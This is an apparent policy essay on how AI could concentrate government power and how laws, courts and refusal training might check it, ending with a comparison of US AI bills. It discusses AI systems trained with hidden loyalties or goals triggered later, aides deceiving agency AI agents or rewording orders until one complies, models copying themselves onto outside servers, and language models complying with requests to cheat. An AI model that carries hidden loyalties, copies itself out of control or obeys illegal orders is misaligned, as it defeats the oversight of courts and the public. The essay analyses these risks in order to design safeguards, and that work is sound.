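Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power, one of which is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one leader or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, even though nobody was planning a coup when the government bought them.

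A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. For example, the head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to later ones, including a model the army eventually buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a trigger appears. But Davidson and colleagues accept that in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that inserting it took a lot of work that coworkers would probably notice.

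Officials with exclusive access to AI that nobody else can match might use it to find weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards before judges, legislators or reporters had anything comparable. The pre-release review already gives some US officials a lead of up to 30 days, which is small at today's pace of AI progress. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it fully automates AI research. At that rate, a 30-day lead would amount to about nine months of progress.

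### Checks built for human speed

In December 2025, Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to an AI workforce that acts much faster.

Judge Lin issued her first injunction for Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is quick for a federal court. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system thinking ten times as fast as a person, and working 24 hours a day instead of eight, would do 30 days of human thinking in a day. At that rate, it would do 510 days of human thinking in 17 days. An agency using many such systems could finish a programme, or redesign it to avoid the expected ruling, before the judge ruled.

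However, judges can issue a temporary order within hours, and many abuses still take time because someone has to make the arrest or close the office. The mismatch in speed is greatest for actions an agency can carry out entirely on computers, such as searching everyone's records. Hadshar also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level, so her argument depends on a forecast of AI progress.

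### Who can see what officials ask a model to do

Some problems don't depend on more powerful AI. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no copy of what officials ask its model or how the model replies. This requirement is reasonable, because armies don't want contractors storing their plans. But it leaves a developer that limits how its model may be used with little way to find out whether officials have ignored those limits. Legislatures often lack access to these exchanges too.

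Outsiders also cannot count on obtaining the conversations through a freedom-of-information request. According to *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026), agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

Officials often answer that a person reviews whatever the AI produces. The Department of Homeland Security has used this argument to avoid classifying some of its tools as high-risk. Froude (2026) calls it a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, and a study of systems already in use gives her some support. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that human oversight meant little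 when the people using a system did not follow its safeguards, and that centralised systems run by security agencies often had no formal oversight.

The researchers chose the cases partly for the public documents available in English, so we cannot infer from the study how common these failures are. It does show that the failures occur in democracies as well as autocracies. The check that human employees provide can disappear even while they remain in their jobs.

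### An order that a court has forbidden

Suppose a federal judge forbids a benefits agency from cutting off payments to people a computer program has flagged as ineligible. That evening, the agency's head decides to continue the cutoffs under another name. AI agents do nearly all the agency's work, and the only people left are the head, a few aides and some technicians.

In an ordinary agency, hundreds of employees would have heard about the ruling. It reaches the AI agents only if someone tells them about it or lets them search court records. An aide could also falsely tell them that a higher court had suspended the ruling. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to be easier to fool in this way than people, because the systems will have less context. The developer can't check how the agency used the agents if its contract forbids it to keep data. People who lose their payments would still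 notice quickly, and their lawyers could go back to the judge. But if the ruling were against secret surveillance, the agency could break it for years without the people being watched finding out.

Whether anyone refuses depends on the model's training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scheme needs 20 employees and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Twenty copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, so if that model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that any copy refuses is also roughly 10%. If its developer has trained it to refuse such orders 95% of the time, the agency staffed by AI looks safer than the one staffed by people.

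That advantage may not last, because an aide can reword the order and try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, about 92%. A human employee would remember the earlier requests and might report them. A model that starts each conversation afresh would have no record of them, so exposing them would depend on the agency keeping a log that someone outside it could read.

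Telling the press is the hardest part to replace. A developer could train its model to contact journalists, but an aide who can deceive the model about a court ruling could also trick it into making a false accusation or revealing a real secret. Forethought suggests software that reports suspicious AI behaviour to a special court or a congressional committee. That seems safer, although a committee run by the president's party might choose not to investigate. Reporters could still turn to the aides and technicians, but there would be so few of them that the agency could easily work out who had talked.

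### Training models to refuse

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how readily AI refuses compared with people. In its experiments, participants could earn more by having an agent cheat for them, for instance by misreporting a die roll. Participants asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal rather than specific instructions. When people explicitly asked for full cheating, language models complied far more often than human agents did. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The stakes were small and the models are now old, so the experiments are weak evidence about how a current model would respond to an official defying a judge.

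The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that developers design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, which borrows from the law on human agents. They remain answerable for their own violations, so that an employer cannot profit by having someone else break the law. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly compares AI agents to soldiers, whom we expect to refuse an order to harm innocent civilians, but adds that people sometimes disagree about what the limits on obedience should be.

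Forethought lists as open questions which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. Davidson and colleagues ask what a model should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. A model could refuse to help an agency violate a binding court order, unless a higher court has suspended it. The model would mostly need reliable access to court records and enough understanding to recognise a blocked programme under a new name. The rule would not address abuses that no judge has yet considered, but it would give courts some of the help they now get from reluctant officials.

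### Whether refusal gives developers too much power

A private company usually trains the model to refuse. The D.C. Circuit worried about developers' influence over their models when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. A company could present its own political preferences as respect for the law, or use the same training to make the model secretly loyal to the company.

Hadshar acknowledges that many safeguards move power between companies and governments. Auditing models for secret loyalties makes it harder for a company to stage a coup. But it would also detect a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company had built to disable its models if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies guards against abuse by the companies but gives officials more power to abuse.

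Defenders of refusal training can reply that training a model to obey every order is also a developer's choice, and that it favours whoever gives the orders. To limit the developer's discretion, a legislature could write the rule, the company could publish how it trained the model to follow it, and outsiders could test the result. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company's training affects all of them.

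This reply works well for a rule about court orders, because judges, not the company, decide what the model must refuse. It works less well for limits that go beyond the law, such as Anthropic's ban on some surveillance that the Pentagon considers legal. There the company is substituting its judgement for the government's, whether or not its judgement is better. A determined government could also avoid the restraint by building its own model.

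Law-following may become a weaker safeguard over time. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) forecasts that AI agents will help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them, and that their abilities will both strengthen and undermine legal institutions.

### AI as a tool of oversight

Courts and legislators already struggle to understand what agencies do. Caputo gives the example of a recent change to one number in a federal air-quality standard, which took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and produced a 200-page explanation. Judges and members of Congress with small staffs cannot check that kind of work, so they mostly check whether the agency followed the right procedure.

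Caputo argues that AI could change this by making complicated decisions easier to understand. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions lie behind an agency's cost estimate and how the result changes without them. Someone denied disability benefits could learn what evidence was missing and get help with an appeal without paying a lawyer. Courts might gain power over an agency that used AI to decide cases, because an order to fix the agency's model would affect every later decision, not just those of one biased official among thousands.

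He thinks existing models could do the simpler parts of this with proper testing, but his broader account is a proposal. He also accepts that AI cannot make legislators supervise an agency if they don't want to. Forethought is optimistic because AI agents write out their reasoning and create records automatically, which in principle makes them much easier to audit than people. But a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer, and the agency still has to let an auditor see the records.

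Overseers who rely on AI also depend on whoever supplies it. Hadshar asks how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in 10 or 20 years. If they all use models from one or two companies, a biased model could mislead them at the same time.

### AI in public-records offices

AI could both help and harm the work of freedom-of-information offices. Large agencies hold tens to hundreds of millions of emails, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, and staff cannot search that many in a reasonable time. AI search could find records that a requester would otherwise never get.

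Agencies also want AI to help decide what to black out. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool for this, the Interior Department uses one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses one from Veritone. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that agencies might withhold even more.

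Adam Marshall, the media lawyer who wrote about records delays for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes grading each task by how likely AI is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. He rates acknowledging requests, answering questions about their progress, and sorting or removing duplicate documents as low-risk, because AI does these things fairly well and mistakes have minor consequences. He rates the decisions at the core of the law as high-risk. He would also test whether a tool gets more releasable information to the public, and faster.

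This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a requester can write back if AI sends her the wrong completion date, but she cannot see what is missing if it wrongly blacks out a paragraph naming a company that officials favoured. A shared tool also makes political interference easier, because one change to its instructions could make it withhold more from everybody, where an official would once have had to persuade many employees. But using the same tool for everyone would also help an honest auditor, who could run it on documents that courts have already ordered agencies to release and count what it hides.

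The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* adds that agencies must not claim to have searched effectively when they used inaccurate tools. Requesters can misuse AI too. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help* (2024) described people asking chatbots to draft appeals against refusals. They could respond instantly to an obscure legal letter, but some appeals cited cases that did not exist, and checking them took staff time and added to the backlog.

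### Whether institutions can set the pace

These dangers would be more manageable if AI changed government slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI sped up drug discovery, for example, new drugs would still need clinical trials that take years. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

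They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace concerned well-specified tasks. Running a ministry is mostly open-ended work, so this gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace officials wholesale.

The institutions that slow AI adoption may not give courts and records offices enough time to adapt, because a president controls many of those inside the executive branch. The White House told agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster, and they can do so before it does the work well. Agencies are already buying redaction tools, although the Justice Department has not issued the guidance on AI that a federal advisory subcommittee asked for in 2024.

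## Laws designed to work under a hostile administration

A president who controls the agencies that oversee AI can defeat a law without repealing it, by leaving posts empty or declining to enforce it. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, proposes that legislators write AI laws that still do some good when this happens.

The essay borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps doing part of its job when a component fails, as when an airliner lands after losing an engine. AI policy has mostly lacked this property because the Biden and Trump administrations both ran it largely from the executive branch. The essay recommends writing powers into statute, giving many of them to people the president does not control, and making laws "somewhat user-agnostic", meaning tolerable even when their authors' opponents are in charge. Maréchal (2026),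 in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, similarly complains that too many tech-policy professionals judge proposals without considering the political context.

This approach needs a Congress that is willing to legislate. According to the essay, a major AI accident could break the deadlock, as the pandemic did. Its two examples of bipartisan legislation are large laws from 2021, but only the infrastructure law was bipartisan. The American Rescue Plan Act passed without any Republican votes, so a crisis may also produce a one-party law that the other party tries to undo.

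### A whistleblower's route around the Labor Department

The essay's first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Suppose an engineer testing a model sees it give usable instructions for attacking a water system, and her managers plan to release the model anyway. The managers may not have broken any law, and existing whistleblower rules mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. The bill would protect her for reporting the problem if she reasonably believed that the developer was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI-related violations of federal law.

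If an AI developer fires a whistleblower, she complains to the Department of Labor. A department friendly to the developer could leave her complaint unanswered, but if it has not issued a final decision within 180 days, she can take her case to a federal district court.

The essay concedes that a hostile administration could still issue a badly reasoned rejection on day 179. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, has a similar 180-day route to court. A worker who receives a final decision within the 180 days can only ask an appeals court to review it, and that court largely defers to the department's findings of fact. If the AI bill works the same way, a quick, hostile decision would hurt the engineer more than no decision. The essay replies that a decision at least puts the administration's position on the record.

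The bill also does nothing to make officials act on her warning. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the bill protects disclosures to an appropriate government agency. If that agency's leaders favour the developer, the bill may save her job without reducing the danger.

### Experts the president cannot dismiss

The essay's other example is technical expertise for Congress and the states. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members nonpartisan scientific analysis. A revived office could tell a committee whether a developer's safety claims make sense, so members would depend less on lobbyists and the White House. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive it in 2023, and the free-market R Street Institute supports the idea.

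A president could not fire the office's staff, but Congress could still close it by ending its funding. A new Republican majority did this to the original office in 1995 and left the law that created it on the books. A statute therefore gives limited protection to an institution whose budget depends on a yearly vote.

The essay suggests a federally funded network of technical experts to help state attorneys general, regulators and courts evaluate AI products. Most attorneys general lack such staff. The network would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, which has had a technology office since 2023. The essay acknowledges that this would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

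The Federal Trade Commission is an odd choice for a design meant to survive a hostile president. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removals, a president can dismiss its commissioners, and a chair loyal to the president could refuse to help a state that was suing a developer friendly to the administration. Federal grants to the states would be safer, but the administration has already threatened to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws. An office that several states paid for and ran together would be the best protected from presidential pressure.

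### What other safeguards can survive

A private right of action lets an injured person sue when officials won't, but its usefulness depends on what the plaintiff can win. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* uses the Privacy Act of 1974 as a warning. In 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud and disclosed information from her mortgage files. Under the Privacy Act, a victim of an unlawful disclosure can sue the agency but not the official, and only for financial losses. The victim can't get a court order to stop further disclosures while the case continues.

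Under the article's proposal, victims could sue officials personally, and the government could not reimburse those officials. A president can pardon a federal crime but cannot cancel damages an official owes a private citizen. Congress could apply this design to officials who leak a developer's confidential test results. However, personal liability might make honest officials hesitate before blocking a dangerous model.

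Fixed terms are meant to protect watchdogs from dismissal, but weak versions do little. After Trump fired five inspectors general in his first term, Congress required presidents to give it 30 days' notice and specific reasons. He violated that rule in January 2025 when he fired 18. A judge declined to reinstate them because Trump could give the required notice and fire them again a month later. The Liberal Currents article recommends fixed terms with dismissal only for cause, and letting courts appoint a temporary inspector general when a post stays vacant for 120 days. Courts already fill some federal prosecutor vacancies this way, but the Justice Department recently fired one of their appointees in a social media post.

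Guaranteed funding also protects an agency from Congress but not from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its funding through the annual budget. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, announced that the bureau would not take its next instalment.

A duty to publish lasts better if a statute imposes it directly on developers. Officials could stop CAISI's public reports with one instruction because CAISI wrote them. Stopping a company from posting a report on its own website would be harder, but someone outside the administration must be able to punish companies for false or missing reports.

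Private verifiers can continue testing when a government laboratory loses staff. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in its analysis of an OpenAI proposal, explains that a required check before release has real force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But if verifiers need a government licence, officials can revoke it. The Institute for Security and Technology also says that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. That is a good argument when the main worry is industry influence, but it does little to address pressure from the White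 House.

### State and foreign law

State laws are the most obvious protection against a hostile president, unless Congress overrides them. But Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could securely handle detailed reports on dangerous models. They think states are better suited to requiring publication, and would prefer confidential reports to go to a federal agency.

Foreign law would remain in force even if Congress overrode state laws. A developer that sells its most capable models in Europe must follow the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. When several governments require similar documents, a company saves little by stopping the work when one government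 loses interest.

Europe is a weaker check on the American government itself. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the area where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose. A developer could also delay a model's European release, and an American president could threaten tariffs to discourage enforcement. Most employees of frontier developers work in the United States, so Winter and Bullock expect European whistleblower rules to produce less information than American ones would.

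### Three bills and the ways they could fail

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft would have established CAISI in statute and given it its own funding. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it was harmful overall because it overrode state laws so broadly.

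The FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, replaced that draft in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican among these four. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from only months earlier would have overridden them and given the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

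All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which the president controls. The table shows what would keep working after different failures. The FRONTIER entries follow the July text, except on state laws, where they assume the revised bill's treatment. The other entries follow the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and statements from the SAFE sponsors.

| What goes wrong | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
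|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce does nothing | Developers still publish frameworks and audits; the Justice Department and states can seek fines | Developers may be unable to get approval for new models | Third parties can still hold developers liable; government testing stops |
| The president tells every federal agency to do nothing | States can still seek federal fines and enforce their own laws | States can enforce their own laws | Liability to third parties and state laws remain |
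| Officials block a model to punish its developer | The order expires after 45 or 90 days, and Commerce must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing | The developer must contest the refusal | The developer must contest the block; the sponsors promise due process |
| Judges side with those officials | The expiry date and reports to Congress remain, but Commerce can renew the order | State laws remain, but the model stays blocked | State laws remain, but the model stays blocked |

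The FRONTIER Act would hold up best against an administration that neglected to enforce it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, developers would send their audit reports to participating state attorneys general as well as to federal officials, and those attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), companies already large enough to be covered would have to publish a safety framework starting a year after enactment, and nothing in that provision makes the duty wait for Commerce's detailed rules.

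The system of independent verifiers would be much easier to sabotage. The Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would license the verifiers. The bill requires the Under Secretary to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before granting a licence, but not that it is independent of the administration. The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence on finding that new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. AI changes every few months, so an official who wanted to remove an inconvenient verifier might easily find a reason to do so.

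The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for which developers the law covers. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants more power. But a hostile official could exempt some developers, and no official could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Raising a threshold would require public notice and comment, so officials would at least have to do it openly.

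MONITOR's approval requirement has a different problem because an administration can abuse it by never answering developers. This would make the law ineffective if developers may release their models when officials miss a deadline, and would let the administration stop any company if silence counts as refusal. Letting developers ask a judge for approval after a deadline would reduce both dangers, as long as judges had their own technical advisers.

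The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. But the Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. A hostile administration could therefore have the power to stop models well before the standards meant to guide that power take effect.

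A court majority hostile to regulation itself would be a more serious problem for all these proposals. It could hold that requiring risk reports violates developers' freedom of speech, which would also threaten similar state laws. European law might then impose the only remaining binding duty to publish.

### Whether a statute can restrain a president

In *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power* (2026), Eddington, of the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that ordinary laws can protect the country from an unscrupulous president. He bases his argument on three bills.

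Senator Sam Ervin's 1973 bill would have made the Justice Department independent and protected the attorney general from dismissal without cause. Eddington thinks the current Supreme Court's view of the president's removal power rules this out. The MARSHALS Act of 2025 would move the US marshals, who help enforce court orders, into the judicial branch. Eddington argues that the Constitution requires armed federal officers to answer ultimately to the president, so any redraft that fixed the legal defect would restore the presidential control the bill was meant to end.

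Representative Jamie Raskin's Protecting Our Democracy Act of 2026 relies more on disclosure. That approach seemed safer until 1 April 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", though no judge had struck the act down. Eddington thinks the same reasoning would let a president ignore other permanent disclosure duties that Congress placed on his office. He concludes that only a constitutional amendment would work.

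His argument is a serious objection to some AI proposals. A president could use the April opinion to resist a law requiring his advisers to list every model whose release they had delayed. An AI inspector general inside the Executive Office of the President would face an older obstacle, because President Clinton's lawyers concluded in 1996 that Congress could not place an inspector general there.

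It is much weaker against laws that regulate companies. A developer required by law to publish a safety framework has no constitutional power to refuse because a president wants it to. The executive branch can decline to enforce that duty, but it cannot stop a lawsuit by a state or private plaintiff whom Congress has allowed to sue. Eddington also accepts that narrow measures aimed at a current abuse, such as a targeted subpoena, can work. After Democrats take control of Congress in January, a committee could subpoena the text of the secret review framework.

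He also expects too much of an amendment when he writes that it would not be "the President's to interpret away". The April opinion was itself an interpretation of the Constitution. An amendment would give officials clearer instructions, but judges and officials would still have to apply them. Thirty-eight states would also have to ratify it first.

### Giving the next administration a weapon

Critics of licensing argue that a regulator with power to block dangerous models could also block models from companies the president dislikes. Supporters can reply that the government already does this with laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. A purpose-built law could require written findings, a hearing and an expiry date.

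This reply is convincing only if the new power replaces the old ones. The July FRONTIER text partly does this, since it would stop federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use other powers if they gave a different reason, such as protecting military supply chains. Even under the bill's own procedure, a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before Commerce needed a fresh finding. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June, and a company with close competitors might never recover from a delay seven times as long.

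Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would give judges more control by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Hashim argued that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

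Anthropic has an interest in making its own products hard to block, but requiring a judge's approval first would also protect its rivals from a vindictive administration. A law could instead let officials stop a model immediately but have the order lapse unless a judge confirms it within, say, ten days. That would limit a political punishment to ten days without delaying the response to an emergency, though it depends on judges scrutinizing national security claims.

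### Emergencies and democratic control

The Asterisk essay concedes that dispersed authority can slow down a good administration and that some state experiments will be unwise. Delay could do serious harm in an emergency. If a model were copying itself onto outside servers, for example, nobody should have to wait for several attorneys general to agree on a response.

Congress could give one official the power to act quickly while dividing the slower work of auditing, publishing and seeking penalties among others. FRONTIER's July text roughly does this. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order a halt, without advance notice if the danger was urgent enough. But if the Secretary ignored the warning, no other federal official could stop the model on that ground. Letting the verifier or a state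 attorney general ask a judge to stop it would provide a second route.

Another objection is that insulating regulators from politics takes decisions away from voters. This is a strong objection to giving officials long terms and barring the president from dismissing them, but a weaker one to most of the other designs. Members of Congress and most state attorneys general are elected, so giving them more power changes which voters have influence but doesn't exclude voters. A few large states might set rules for everyone, but Congress could address that with a national standard that left some enforcement power outside the president's control.

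### Building capacity before writing strict rules

Winter and Bullock worry more about governments regulating AI badly than about presidents ignoring the rules. They think AI may transform society within ten years, but nobody can predict its abilities or dangers well enough to write detailed rules now. Governments also need years to hire experts and learn how to handle sensitive information. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that the government should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps many options open and because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it.

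Their proposals include confidential reporting, published safety information, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at AI companies and higher pay for government experts. They argue that these measures would burden developers very little. A reporting rule proposed under Biden would have meant about five companies each emailing the government every few months. In their view, even a programme that is 95% likely to be useless could be worthwhile, because it might improve how society handles the most important invention in history.

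Building government expertise takes money and also creates a risk that the government will misuse it. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that skill in safety testing helps a government protect people much more than threaten them. CAISI's experience only partly supports this argument, since its tests continued to inform officials after its public reports stopped. A law that funded CAISI and required it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would serve Winter and Bullock's purpose better than funding alone.

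Winter and Bullock disagree more directly with the Asterisk essay about how much the statute itself should specify. They want an agency to define which models count as frontier models, because legislators can't keep up. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. But an agency that can update a definition quickly can also use it to exempt political allies or target opponents. To limit this, Congress could write the publication duties and a minimum level of coverage into the statute, and let the agency add models only by a public rule that a court can review.

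Winter and Bullock would rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, but White House oversight offers no protection when the administration itself is hostile. Their argument for waiting has also weakened since they wrote in April. They accept that stronger rules may become necessary if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. Both conditions look closer to being met after the Hugging Face break-in and METR's study of Anthropic.

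### Getting a president to sign

A president has little reason to sign a law that assumes he will abuse his power. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did in 1974 when President Ford vetoed amendments that strengthened FOIA. Democrats will not have that many seats in January, so they would need many Republican votes or a bill Trump would accept.

A delayed start might help. If Congress enacted the SAFE draft in July 2027, most of its provisions would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, when a new president takes office. Neither party knows who that will be, so both would have some reason to want limits on the winner. But Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly.
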